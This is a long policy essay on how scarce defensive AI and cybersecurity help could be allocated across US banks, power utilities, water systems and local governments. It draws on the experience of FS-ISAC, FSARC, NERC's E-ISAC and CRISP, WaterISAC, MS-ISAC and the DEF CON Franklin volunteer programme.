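Suppose a bank finds malicious software sending data from a cashier's computer to an unfamiliar server. The bank doesn't have to tell FS-ISAC, because sharing is voluntary. If it does, FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules* set out what happens next.

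An analyst at the Ohio bank submits a report and marks how widely members may share it. If the analyst doesn't mark it, members may share it only with colleagues who need it and contractors bound to secrecy. Software checks that the report comes from a member and extracts technical traces, such as the server's address. FS-ISAC's systems and analysts compare these traces with other sources and prepare an alert, which doesn't name the bank unless it agrees.

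A large bank with the automated feed can have its systems look for that server almost at once. A bank with a single login depends on one employee, who may be on holiday, to read the alert. A credit union on the critical-only option receives an alert only if FS-ISAC decides that the attack threatens the sector.

Banks are more willing to report embarrassing problems to FS-ISAC because they can do so anonymously and because it keeps supervisors out of its member channels. FS-ISAC also invites members to submit flaws that are not yet public, so a bank with a strong AI model could use it to warn the others about a flaw in software they all run.

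### The attacks of 2012 and 2013

FS-ISAC helped to coordinate the response to the attacks of 2012 and 2013, which flooded US banks' websites with traffic.

Sharing can help against this kind of attack. If the first bank hit shares a list of the machines that sent the traffic, the next can prepare to filter them out. But it is hard to tell how much sharing contributes to any improvement, because banks can also buy extra network capacity or hire a company to filter traffic, and the largest banks have the most money for both. The episode suggests that competing banks will cooperate during an attack, but it doesn't show how many hours of disruption FS-ISAC prevented.

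FS-ISAC's record of sharing threat information is also weak evidence that it could ration anything. A bank that shares a list of hostile addresses still has the list, and a thousand other banks can use it that afternoon, but a security engineer who spends the week at JPMorgan is not available to a credit union in Nebraska. Because FS-ISAC built its reputation by distributing information, which doesn't run out, it has rarely had to tell a member that another member needed help more.

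### Eight banks build their own centre

In 2016 eight banks decided they needed more than FS-ISAC's ordinary services. They were JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, BNY Mellon and State Street. Their chief executives came together that year, and in October FS-ISAC (2016) announced the resulting Financial Systemic Analysis & Resilience Center (FSARC).

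The banks wanted deeper analysis of attacks that could spread through the financial system. BNY Mellon and State Street, for instance, hold securities on behalf of other institutions, so a long failure at either would quickly hurt firms that had not been attacked. FSARC was meant to bring the eight banks' security teams together with the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. Executives from Bank of America and JPMorgan ran it at first.

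The banks may also have wanted to show regulators that they were acting. American Banker's *FS-ISAC Establishes Big Bank Group to Tackle Systemic Risk* noted that a week before the announcement, regulators had advanced a plan for tougher cybersecurity standards at the largest banks. That can't be the whole explanation, because the chief executives had begun planning months earlier.

FSARC's founders were banks that Homeland Security had designated as critical to the US financial system, according to CyberScoop's *Big banks form new cyber resilience center*. FSARC planned to add other institutions interested in similar work, but the announcement included no entry criteria that a smaller bank could try to meet.

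Smaller banks were to receive FSARC's findings and suggested defences through FS-ISAC. This helped them, since few could have paid for such research. But they had no part in choosing what FSARC studied, and they did not get the working relationship with federal investigators. A centre that studies threats to the whole system is also unlikely to spend much time on software that only community banks use.

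There is a good case for protecting the eight banks first, because so many other firms depend on them. But FSARC suggests that when a shared service is too slow or too shallow for large banks, they build their own and pass on some of the results. Their access to Mythos began in much the same way.

### How officials responded to Mythos

JPMorgan was the only bank among Anthropic's named launch partners in April 2026, but others soon had the model. techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* cites a source saying Bank of America had been testing it internally, and Morgan Stanley's chief executive told analysts that his bank also had permission to use it. All three banks had helped found FSARC. FS-ISAC's visible contribution has been advice, collected on its *Frontier AI* page.

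That month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the largest banks to discuss the model. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said in a speech on 27 April, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026), that banks of all sizes had expressed concern about access to Mythos. She promised to keep banks informed of the risks and to review supervisory guidance, but did not promise to help anyone get the model.

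The Treasury hosted the roundtable where she spoke. Some participants saw benefits in sandboxes, protected settings where smaller firms could experiment with AI, according to its *AI Innovation Series* (2026). The department said the talks would inform its policy recommendations. It ended the series in May with a statement about encouraging adoption and making rules clearer. That statement, *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* (2026), included no plan to give smaller banks access.

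Officials were producing guidance before Mythos. In February the Treasury published a glossary of AI terms and a framework with 230 control objectives (American Banker, *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*). According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) advised in the spring that banks would be better protected if they patched promptly and used AI tools to watch for vulnerabilities. This advice is sound, but a bank needs staff and money to follow it.

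European supervisors were more direct. The European Central Bank told banks to speed up their technical fixes. At the end of May, *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026) noted that US regulators had still set no formal expectations. In a joint statement published that month by the FCA, the UK's financial conduct regulator, British authorities told firms to consider automated and AI-enabled defences. Telling banks to fix things faster at least addresses the slow part of remediation, but it doesn't supply the engineers to do the work.

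The sharpest criticism in Washington came from Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, who wrote to Bessent on 3 June that officials had "merely convened a meeting with big bank CEOs" and asked Anthropic for access of their own. Warren opposes the administration's bank deregulation in general, and the meeting may well have prompted useful repairs. But her letter also raised a narrower objection that deserves an answer, about a proposal by the OCC and another supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), to let examiners act on an unsafe practice only if it was "likely" to cause material financial harm.

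Suppose an AI model finds a serious flaw in a bank's wire-transfer system that nobody has yet exploited. An examiner might be able to show that a damaging theft is possible, but not that it is likely. AI models are now finding thousands of such flaws. The proposed rule would therefore weaken supervisors' main advantage over AI developers, the power to order a bank to fix something.

Supervisors can also see banks' network diagrams and detailed penetration test results (records of how far a hired attacker got). These documents could show which banks most need help. In July the Fed, the FDIC and the OCC agreed on a common way to handle them (Orrick, *Federal banking agencies coordinate handling of ‘highly sensitive’ exam materials*, 2026). If the agencies suffer a material breach of confidential supervisory information, they will tell the affected banks within 72 hours of discovering it (Federal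 Reserve, 2026). Anthropic has no comparable documents for the whole sector, and FS-ISAC knows only what its members choose to report.

### Guidance for small banks, and perhaps help through their suppliers

American Banker reported that community bankers had worried about defending themselves while large banks got early access to Mythos. The June executive order directed agencies to help community banks get access to security tools, and community bankers had already asked for a clearinghouse like Gold Eagle in an action plan. But nothing supervisors did in 2026 gave a community bank or credit union a model.

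Credit unions received similar treatment. Their federal regulator, the National Credit Union Administration, relayed 11 Treasury recommendations for a period of heightened threats and offered a free self-assessment tool, according to its *2026 cybersecurity and credit union system resilience report* (2026). The tool can show a credit union that it patches too slowly, but it doesn't supply staff to do the patching.

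Small banks can get access to defensive AI without their supervisors' help, through Anthropic's public models, OpenAI's subsidies or Claude Security. ARY News' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* notes that Claude Security is open to a wider set of organisations than Mythos. Cost remains a difficulty even for the largest banks, though JPMorgan can afford the protection. PYMNTS's *Banks Grow Weary Over Cost of AI-Powered Threat Protections* (2026) reports that in December JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, compared paying AI companies for protection against AI threats to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists."

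A model of their own may not be the most useful help for many small banks. The ICBA, the community bankers' trade association, says AI will often reach them inside a product they already buy, for example from a core provider, which supplies the software that keeps a bank's accounts. *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (Ni, 2026) reports that community banks rely on such vendors to keep up with AI, and that their executives want regulatory standards to deal with the added risk.

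If 600 community banks use the same core provider, giving a few engineers at that provider a strong model could do more for the banks than giving each bank its own login. Supervisors already have some authority here, since the OCC examines certain services that outside companies provide to banks, often jointly with the Fed and the FDIC (OCC, 2026). Examiners could ask each large core provider whether it has scanned its software with a current model, how many serious flaws it found and how many it has fixed.

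### Could the members rank one another?

Suppose an AI developer offered FS-ISAC 50 security engineers for three months. FS-ISAC would be well placed to deliver the help, since it knows its members and also admits core providers, but deciding who should get it first would be harder. Ranking by size would send the engineers to the banks that founded FSARC, which already employ large security teams. Most of the engineers might go to core providers and mid-sized banks if the ranking were based on how much difference they would make.

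The board would then have to tell the members who pay the most that they came last. It might do so, because large banks also lose money when thieves get into a small one. But the directors answer to the members and often work for the largest of them, so they would be under pressure to find reasons to rank those banks higher. They would resist that pressure more easily if they had published a rule before anyone knew which banks it would favour.

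Competition law is another complication because the members are rivals, and a bank near the bottom of the list could claim that its competitors had kept a security tool from it. FS-ISAC forbids group boycotts. Its staff and committees also may not recommend the coordinated adoption of any company's product, so steering the whole sector towards Mythos instead of GPT-6 Cyber could break the rules. Lawyers could probably design a scheme that avoided the problem, for example by letting each bank choose its own developer, but they would need to do it before an emergency.

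A member bank that disliked its place on the list could complain to the board that had approved it, vote for different directors or leave, but banks outside FS-ISAC would have none of these options. Supervisors couldn't easily check the list, because FS-ISAC admits their staff to its channels only for purposes such as protecting their own agencies' systems. FS-ISAC runs a separate forum for central banks and supervisors, but it doesn't count the forum's subscribers as members.

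Supervisors could use their examination records to rank the banks and leave FS-ISAC to deliver the help. Supervisors don't depend on membership dues, and Congress can question them. But a bank near the top of the list would know that its examiner considered it badly defended, and it might share less with that examiner the following year.

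## Electricity: a sharing centre inside the body that enforces the rules

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, can penalise power companies for weak security. It also runs the centre to which they report their security problems, the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC). North American power companies have long lived with this arrangement, which worries banks. NERC set up the centre in 1999, and US regulators certified NERC as the enforcer of reliability rules only in 2006.

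### How NERC makes and enforces rules

NERC's board adopts a standard, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) then decides whether to make it binding. Canadian authorities oversee NERC in Canada. The security standards require companies to sort their computer systems by the harm a failure could do, control who can reach them, manage patches and plan for recovery after an attack. NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) lists two more standards for adoption, one on monitoring traffic inside a company's network and one on physical security.

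The standards cover the bulk power system, the large power stations and high-voltage lines that serve nearly 400 million people. A town utility that only buys electricity and delivers it over low-voltage lines may fall outside most of the rules, so NERC tends to know least about the smallest operators.

NERC can also alert the industry and, with higher-level alerts, require companies to report their progress. It used this power when data centres began to disconnect from the grid without warning. After a lower-level alert in September 2025, its board approved a stronger one on 16 April 2026, for publication around 4 May. The draft listed actions that NERC considered essential and asked companies whether they had taken them.

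No AI developer has a comparable tool. If a vendor released a patch for a common breaker controller, NERC could ask every company under its rules how many of its controllers still ran the old version, and publish the total. That would provide the count of installed fixes that Project Glasswing lacks. NERC has already issued an alert about Log4j, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. But such alerts are better for tracking repairs than for prompting them, since 18 days is a long time to wait when attackers are already using a flaw. E-ISAC can send its own bulletins within hours.

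### A charge instead of membership dues

FS-ISAC depends on dues that banks choose to pay. NERC funds E-ISAC with part of what it charges the industry, and electricity customers ultimately bear the cost, so a utility saves nothing by staying out. In *Testimony of Michael Ball* (Ball, 2025), E-ISAC's chief executive, who is also a senior vice president of NERC, told Congress that E-ISAC serves more than 1,900 member and partner organisations and that its members account for over 85% of the electricity meters in North America.

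The charge probably helps E-ISAC reach small utilities, but these figures can't show how much. Large utilities would probably join anyway, and a count of meters gives one utility with two million customers the same weight as 400 utilities with 5,000 each, so the missing 15% of meters could belong to many small utilities.

NERC's charge is compulsory, but utilities still dispute its size. In July the American Public Power Association (2026), which represents community-owned utilities, complained with two allied groups that NERC's charges would rise from $78 million in 2022 to $153 million by 2029. They asked NERC to keep annual increases below 10%, instead of the planned 10.3%, and to check whether its spending on AI security duplicated federal work. The groups did not oppose spending that NERC could justify, and it is fair to ask what the money achieves. But if NERC paid for engineers to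 help the weakest utilities, it would have to justify the cost to better-protected utilities that paid the charge without receiving that help.

NERC is at least better set up than FS-ISAC to host that argument. Its technical committee on reliability and security has separate seats for municipal utilities, cooperatives (customer-owned utilities) and small electricity customers. A lawyer from New Jersey's Division of Rate Counsel, which represents utility customers, holds the small-customer seat. The committee doesn't ration anything today, but a cooperative could make its case there.

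### Keeping reports away from enforcement staff

A cooperative might discover that a contractor left a remote login open on a control-room computer for three months. The cooperative may have broken a mandatory standard, and it would need help to find out whether anyone got in.

The cooperative can call E-ISAC's 24-hour desk, whose staff do not carry out compliance reviews. E-ISAC's *Information Sharing Guide* (2026) promises that a strict code of conduct keeps E-ISAC separate from NERC's enforcement functions. E-ISAC removes details that could identify the cooperative before warning other members, unless the cooperative agrees to be named. Members can also post on E-ISAC's portal without attribution.

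This protects the report but does not excuse the violation. An auditor who finds the open login independently can still act on it, and the utility must still file any report that the standards require. NERC can also change the standards in response to general trends that E-ISAC notices. That is a sensible use of the information, although a utility might hesitate to report a problem if it thought doing so would help produce a new rule.

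NERC's sharing and enforcement sides are also close. Its minutes list E-ISAC's chief executive and the senior vice president for regulatory oversight among the staff at the same board meetings. This isn't improper, but utilities have to rely on a code of conduct for the protection that banks get from having a sharing centre outside their regulator.

The evidence that utilities trust the code is thin. E-ISAC's guide quotes a cooperative leader who called it "the gold standard for information sharing," but E-ISAC chose the quotations. Ball told Congress that the separation maintains trust, but he runs the centre. Membership figures don't prove trust either, because a utility can read alerts for years without reporting a problem. A more useful figure would be the share of known incidents that members reported voluntarily before an auditor or a journalist found them.

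Utilities also want protection from lawsuits. In November they joined other industries in asking Congress to renew the 2015 information-sharing law, according to *Electric utilities join industries urging renewal of cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026). Ball had testified a year earlier that the law's expiry would not immediately affect E-ISAC's operations, because E-ISAC is a private body. A lapse might still make its members more cautious.

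Perhaps the best sign of trust is that many large utilities let a programme managed by E-ISAC collect data from their own networks.

### Sensors for those who could pay

The Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP) is a partnership between E-ISAC and the Energy Department. It is the electricity industry's closest precedent for rationing defensive AI, because it depends on equipment and expert analysts as well as information.

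A participating utility installs a device that collects data about traffic on its information technology network, which serves the office side of the business. Analysts at E-ISAC and the national laboratories search the data for signs of known attackers, with help from government intelligence that utilities can't get elsewhere. If a billing computer at one utility has been contacting a server used by foreign spies, the analysts can warn that utility and look for the same pattern at others. The utility keeps ownership of its data and can talk to the analysts directly. The devices do not cover the operational technology that opens breakers, so an attacker who reached it by another route might go unnoticed.

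CRISP's clearest success involved Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that kept hidden access to American infrastructure so that it could disrupt services later. CRISP began reporting on the group in October 2022, seven months before Microsoft and CISA described it publicly. Ball did not say how many utilities found or removed intruders during those months. He noted that no cyberattack is known to have cut off power in North America, but many things besides CRISP could explain that.

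CRISP participants pay a fee, and together they serve more than 90% of US electricity customers. Ball's testimony doesn't give the number of participating utilities, which would be more revealing. If a country had 100 utilities and the ten largest served 90% of customers, a programme could reach that level with only ten members. Those ten might be enough to spot a national campaign early, but nobody would be watching the other 90 networks. E-ISAC does pass on signs of attack from CRISP to utilities outside it, and a small utility can search for them if it has someone who knows how.

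In 2018 the Energy Department started CRISP +30 to help utilities with fewer customers, mostly cooperatives and municipal utilities, take part. It has cost about $3 million a year. If the name means 30 extra utilities, that is roughly $100,000 a year for each, which shows how much even passive monitoring can cost when it includes people to interpret the results.

Ball asked Congress for enough money to keep CRISP +30 stable and let it grow. He said any increase would add utilities that supply important defence sites. Choosing among small operators by the sites they supply is better than counting their customers. A cooperative with 6,000 customers could rank ahead of a suburban utility with 100,000 if it powered an air base. The same reasoning would favour a utility that supplies the only hospital in a region, but Ball's case to Congress was about defence.

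A defensive AI programme funded by fees could, like CRISP, quickly cover most customers while leaving out most of the operators that need help. The Energy Department needed a separate subsidy to reach some of those operators, and whether that subsidy continues depends on Congress.

### AI tools for power companies

Early in 2026, as AI developers prepared to release stronger models, the Trump administration encouraged them to talk to utility executives, Michael Coe of the American Public Power Association told S&P Global in July. He added that the industry and government would need to produce and install fixes as quickly as the models found flaws.

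Large companies have been prominent in the talks since then. *Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid defense* (Mak, 2026) reports that OpenAI hosted security chiefs from a dozen major utilities in July. In September its chief executive met power company executives at a meeting of the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association for investor-owned utilities. Duke Energy, Exelon, Southern and NextEra attended. OpenAI says another gathering, around the start of that month, drew utilities that together serve more than half of the US population. As with CRISP, a few very large companies could account for most of that figure.

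Even large utilities can't always buy what they want. John McCarrick, OpenAI's head of global energy policy, told Mak that utilities face spending restrictions that big banks do not. State regulators generally decide which costs an investor-owned utility may recover through its rates. A company that spent $5 million scanning its software might have to persuade a state commission that customers should pay for it. NERC can require better security but does not set rates, so an allocator would need to know whether a utility could afford the help after any free credits ran out.

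OpenAI gave its first training pilot to the sharing centre for state and local governments, and its September announcement did not mention a role for E-ISAC. Some municipal utilities belong to the state and local centre, but E-ISAC has two services that would be useful to any developer trying to help power companies.

One of them, VISOR, uses public search tools to look for members' systems that anyone can reach from the internet, along with signs of outdated software and unsafe settings. E-ISAC's analysts check serious findings before they send a report. A check like this might have warned the victims of the Iran-linked attacks. It could also help an allocator rank utilities by exposure without asking any to admit a weakness. The other is a programme for suppliers, which had 22 equipment makers and security firms in December 2025. A developer that wanted one repair to reach many power companies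 could start with those firms.

The Energy Department is developing its own tools. Energy Central's *Government Seeks Private Backers To Deploy AI To Protect Electric Grid* describes griDNA, a system from Sandia National Laboratories that combines network data with physical measurements from the grid to detect attacks and faults. If a breaker opened just after an unusual login, for example, such a system could connect the two events. It runs on cheap single-board computers, so small utilities could probably afford the hardware. The department was looking for private partners to deploy it, because private companies own about 90% of US grid assets.

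Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026) reports that officials also say AI is helping them find weaknesses in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another. The modelling may be more useful for allocation than the search for weaknesses, because it could show that a small substation supplies both a water plant and a hospital, which neither a customer count nor an application form would reveal.

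The department is paying for the American Public Power Association's Cybersecurity Accelerator Program, which assesses public power utilities' security, including their operational technology, but does not provide an AI model. Utilities can earn a gold, platinum or diamond designation. The association extended the first application period by a month so that more could take part. The assessments could show where engineers would help most, but utilities have to apply, and those with no security staff are probably the least likely to apply.

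### Using the regulator's knowledge without scaring utilities into silence

An allocator needs to know how much harm a utility's failure would cause and how badly defended the utility is. NERC's regulatory staff can ask about potential harm without discouraging anyone from reporting problems, and the standards already require companies to sort their systems by it. But utilities tell E-ISAC about their weak defences in confidence. If NERC openly used those reports to rank utilities, its enforcement staff would learn from the ranking which utilities to investigate.

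NERC could divide the decision between its regulatory staff and E-ISAC. If it had 20 AI-equipped engineers to assign for three months, the regulatory staff could publish a rule based on potential harm, which might put 60 utilities in the first group. E-ISAC could then choose 20 of the 60 privately, using VISOR and what members had told it, and send the engineers without telling the enforcement staff where they were going. A utility that wasn't chosen could check whether it belonged in the first group but couldn't find out why E-ISAC had preferred another member. To have that choice checked, it would need a reviewer who could see the confidential reports and had no part in enforcement.

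The engineers' findings could also be used against a utility, as banks fear with Gold Eagle, because the standards might require it to deal with some of the problems the engineers find. With FERC's agreement, NERC could offer a limited grace period for these problems, provided the utility reduced the danger in the meantime. Without a grace period, the utilities with the most to fix would have the strongest reason to turn the engineers away.

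Small distribution utilities outside the mandatory standards would need another way onto the list, perhaps through E-ISAC or the Energy Department. Few other sectors could copy this plan, because it relies on binding standards and a compulsory charge. In the water sector, for example, the federal government has only weak authority over utilities' cybersecurity.

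## Water utilities and local governments: the operators least able to pay

The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, which supply the same people year-round. More than 91% of them serve fewer than 10,000 people, and more than 81% serve fewer than 3,300, according to *Research-Driven Resilience* (Tisdale, 2026). Tisdale, who used to work on the National Security Council, told a House subcommittee that most rural systems depend on a single operator, who treats the water, reads meters, drives the truck and takes phone calls.

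In late July 2026, intruders got into more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, and about a dozen states later reported similar activity, according to SiliconANGLE's *DEF CON hackers launch Water Watch Center to defend small water utilities* (2026). Officials suspected Iran but had not confirmed its involvement.

### Most of the people, about 1% of the utilities

WaterISAC, the sector's information-sharing centre, relies on its members' dues and gets no state or federal grants. About 680 water and wastewater systems belong to it, roughly 1% of the total, according to *Identifying and Addressing Cybersecurity Challenges to Protect America's Water Infrastructure* (Dewhirst, 2026). Dewhirst is an executive at Fairfax Water, a large Virginia utility, and sits on WaterISAC's board.

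Corman (2026), in *Research-Driven Resilience*, gave the same House subcommittee a lower figure of about 420 community systems. His figure is older than Dewhirst's. It comes from a July 2024 announcement, when WaterISAC had just passed 600 members and a little over 70% of them were utilities.

The members nevertheless serve most of the country's population, about 60% in January 2024 according to Dewhirst (2024) and nearly 70% that July according to WaterISAC (2024). As with CRISP in the electricity industry, a programme limited to members could cover most customers and still exclude nearly all the utilities.

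WaterISAC sets its dues by the number of people a utility serves. The table shows what four utilities that supply only drinking water would pay in 2026.

| People served | Annual dues | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $125 | 12.5 cents |
| 9,000 | $325 | 3.6 cents |
| 150,000 | $2,550 | 1.7 cents |
| 1.5 million | $8,500 | 0.6 cents |

Small utilities pay more per person, but $125 a year is not much even for a village, and it covers any number of employees. Many small utilities pay nothing. In February 2024 WaterISAC and the National Rural Water Association (NRWA), whose state affiliates serve more than 31,000 utilities, announced free access for the smallest ones. WaterISAC said NRWA had 25,000 members serving 3,300 people or fewer. Two years later WaterISAC had only about 680 utilities of any size. If it had 420 in July 2024, it is adding about 160 a year and would need about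 150 years to enrol those 25,000.

So price can't be the main obstacle. In July 2026 the two organisations extended the offer to NRWA members serving fewer than 10,000 people, who can apply for a free year until 31 December, according to WaterISAC (2026). The free year saves these utilities a small fee but doesn't give their staff time to read the alerts.

Small utilities are less equipped than large ones to use WaterISAC's advice on Mythos. WaterISAC's *Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) encouraged members, especially chief information security officers, to read an industry briefing that came with talking points for executives and boards. Fairfax Water has dedicated security staff who could use the briefing. A utility whose operator also reads the meters has no chief information security officer, and the town council may serve as its board.

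### The EPA's attempt to inspect

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is the sector risk management agency for water and also regulates drinking water. State agencies do most of the enforcement and periodically audit each public water system through a sanitary survey.

On 3 March 2023 the EPA told the states in a memorandum that existing rules already required them to check the cybersecurity of operational technology during these surveys or through an equivalent process. Inspectors were already visiting the utilities, so the government could have learned, without a new law, about thousands that had never joined a sharing centre.

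On 17 April, Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa asked a federal appeals court to review the memorandum, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams. NRWA and the American Water Works Association (AWWA) joined them. According to AWWA (2023), the two associations argued that the EPA had not followed the process Congress had set up, and that states lacked the staff, laws and procedures to do the work, so utilities risked violations they could not prepare for. They also feared that the survey results could become public. Iowa objected to the cost, and its attorney general claimed in *Attorney General Bird Glad Biden Administration Withdraws Water Rule* (2023) that the mandate would have significantly raised water prices in small towns.

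ASDWA's *EPA’s Cybersecurity Approach on Pause Following Court Order* (2023) reported that the court paused the memorandum on 12 July at the associations' request. ASDWA is the association of state drinking water regulators, whose members would have had to carry out the inspections. The EPA withdrew the memorandum on 12 October, citing the lawsuit, according to ASDWA's *EPA Withdraws Memorandum Requiring Cybersecurity Assessments in Sanitary Surveys* (2023). When the court paused the policy, it did not decide whether the agency had the power to adopt it.

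The objection about secrecy was sound. If a survey recorded that anyone on the internet could switch off a town's pumps, and state law let anyone request the survey, the inspection would have made the town less safe. State regulators raised this problem themselves when ASDWA (2024) told Congress that many states lack the authority to keep such information confidential, and that the drinking-water law was not designed for cybersecurity. An allocator that asks states to rank their weakest utilities would face the same problem.

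### What the EPA could contribute as an allocator

The EPA knows little about which utilities are badly defended. A 2018 law requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to consider cyber risks in their safety assessments and emergency plans. They must certify to the EPA that they have done this, but they don't have to show anyone the documents. The agency knows that a utility has finished its assessment, but not whether the utility found an unprotected pump controller. The law exempts systems serving fewer than 3,300 people, which make up more than 81% of community systems.

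Tisdale cites a 2024 EPA survey, documented by the agency's inspector general, that found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97 drinking water systems serving 26 million people. Those systems serve an average of almost 270,000 people each, so the survey is more useful for ranking cities than villages.

The EPA could not make a utility install a fix, because Congress has set no minimum cybersecurity standards for water systems. The agency also has little money to offer utilities. The Energy Department's cybersecurity office gets roughly $200 million a year, while several agencies share responsibility for water. One EPA grant programme for midsize and large water systems can pay for security work. Its authorised budget is $50 million a year, but its first round offered $9.5 million.

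A bill in Congress would create a water organisation modelled on NERC, in which utilities and security experts would write requirements and help enforce them. The Association of Metropolitan Water Agencies, for which Dewhirst testified, wants Congress to explore the idea, provided that federal money comes with any new duties. The association is right to ask for federal money. A charge on customers' bills can support NERC because a large power company has millions of customers, but an annual charge of $2 per person would raise only $3,000 in a town of 1,500.

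For now, the EPA is better able to set priorities than to deliver help. It could publish a rule for ranking utilities by the harm their failure would cause, and Congress could question it about the result. Small utilities would probably accept help more readily from NRWA, which helped defeat the inspections, than from the EPA.

### How MS-ISAC lost most of its members

Many local governments run a water system alongside their schools, courts and emergency lines. For two decades they could get cybersecurity help from the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which the non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS) operates. Federal support for MS-ISAC began in 2005, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026). That funding paid for threat warnings, help during attacks and a security operations centre, where analysts watch for intrusions, all free to members.

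In March 2025 CISA cut $10 million, about half of MS-ISAC's budget, according to the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026). The remaining federal money stopped at the end of September, when CISA's agreement with CIS expired. GovTech's *Texas Purchases Statewide MS-ISAC Membership Under New Model* reports that the government's reasons included overlap with other federal programmes. CIS kept the services going at a cost of about $1 million a month.

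MS-ISAC now charges fees based on an organisation's annual operating budget, and a state can buy a membership that covers every public body within its borders. According to CIS figures reported by Cybersecurity Dive, the centre had 18,574 members on the day federal funding ended and 5,618 by June 2026, a fall of about 70%. The June 2026 members were 21 states, two territories, roughly 2,700 local bodies and 2,895 organisations covered by statewide memberships.

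CIS subsidises membership for some of the poorest local governments. In June, 254 (16%) of its 1,592 member jurisdictions with budgets below $25 million were getting free or discounted membership. CIS would not say how long the discounts would last.

The fall in membership probably overstates the loss of protection. Thousands of organizations had neither paid nor cancelled, and when CIS began to remove them, it started with those that used few of its services. Kentucky left because it decided membership was not worth the money. Washington State's departure is more worrying because the state left over a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local organizations lost what the state's technology agency called a shared picture of the threats.

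MS-ISAC has maintained its information better than its contact with members. In June it was still collecting data from about 400,000 protected devices and nearly 1,100 network sensors, with only slight declines, and its president said its intelligence was as good as before. But it had cut staff, and new members now get a self-guided website tour instead of a welcome from a person. The loss of personal contact matters for defensive AI because the members who most need help are also the most likely to need a person to explain it.

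States have made up part of the loss. Eleven had committed to statewide memberships by February 2026, according to StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026), and sixteen had them by November. Texas alone paid for membership for more than 6,000 public bodies, through November 2026. But by June, all the statewide memberships had added fewer than 3,000 organisations. If that count included Texas, as seems likely, more than half of the Texan bodies had not signed up for a service their state had already paid for. Uptake of WaterISAC's free offer among small water utilities was similarly low.

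Federal money may return by other routes. GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner proposed a bill in June to restore MS-ISAC's funding. Local governments can also spend a federal cybersecurity grant on MS-ISAC membership, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*. Tisdale, who helped design that grant programme, says it shuts out rural water utilities because applicants must pay part of the cost and wait for repayment, and because the competition favours places that employ professional grant writers.

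### An AI pilot for local governments

OpenAI chose MS-ISAC in September 2026 for a pilot aimed at the public and water sectors. Participants will use the company's models to find, confirm, prioritize and help fix flaws, according to StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026). OpenAI is combining access to Daybreak with guided training, and says access is useful only to defenders who have the training and support to use it.

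That is a better design than handing out credits. In a 2024 survey, 80% of responding local governments had fewer than five dedicated security employees, and a CIS manager told StateScoop that a city or county office may have one person for all its computing. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI has not said how many organisations are in the first group, so the pilot could be a test with a dozen cities or something larger. If OpenAI later wants to reach local governments through MS-ISAC's membership list, the list will have about 13,000 fewer names than it had in September 2025.

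The need is growing. *AI is supercharging vulnerability discovery* (Quinlan, 2026) reports that experts are telling state and local governments to treat outages as a "new normal" because researchers are finding so many more flaws.

### Volunteers for 21 utilities

The volunteer scheme DEF CON Franklin starts by pairing small water utilities with security experts instead of giving them software. The DEF CON hacker conference, the University of Chicago and NRWA launched it in late 2024. Its co-founder, Jake Braun, had to close the sign-up page after 350 people volunteered, according to The Record's *DEF CON volunteers step up to help water sector*.

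Cybersecurity Dive reports that by the summer of 2026 Franklin had sent 27 volunteers to 21 utilities in seven states, and was still working with six of those utilities. It had 350 willing experts to draw on, but was slow to find utilities that would let strangers in and had time to work with them. NRWA recruited the first seven utilities by vouching for the volunteers. Some utilities later dropped out because they had lead pipes or chemical contamination to deal with.

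The volunteers mostly did basic work, such as changing default passwords, turning on multifactor authentication (a second check at sign-in) and mapping networks that past contractors had installed without documenting. Almost none of the utilities had a written plan for responding to an attack. In Wilder, Idaho, where two or three people run the town, the superintendent of public works learned to set up multifactor authentication and then taught her counterparts from neighbouring towns. Franklin's count of 21 leaves out this kind of help passed between towns, though nobody knows how common it is.

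Franklin also looked at the free products that security companies offer water utilities and found most of them useless in practice. One company gave away software licences that worked only on an expensive device. Another offered free monitoring, but only a paid consultant could interpret the data. Braun called such products "free like a puppy". OpenAI's credits could also be of little use without further spending.

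### Free monitoring, with volunteers on call

In August 2026 Franklin began funding five security companies to monitor the networks of utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people, and NRWA runs a new Water Watch Center to collect the companies' findings. When the software detects a possible attack, the company sends the utility a report, and the utility can fix the problem itself or ask for a volunteer, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Volunteers also install the connection, a step that had turned out to be one of the most expensive.

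Geller's *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (2026) reported in November that the centre was helping utilities in 26 states. Nearly 100 utilities had contacted the centre since August, but only the first of them were under round-the-clock monitoring, according to Industrial Cyber Brief's *Nearly 100 small water utilities seek free cybersecurity monitoring* (2026). Even if all of them join, they will make up only about 0.2% of the community water systems small enough to qualify.

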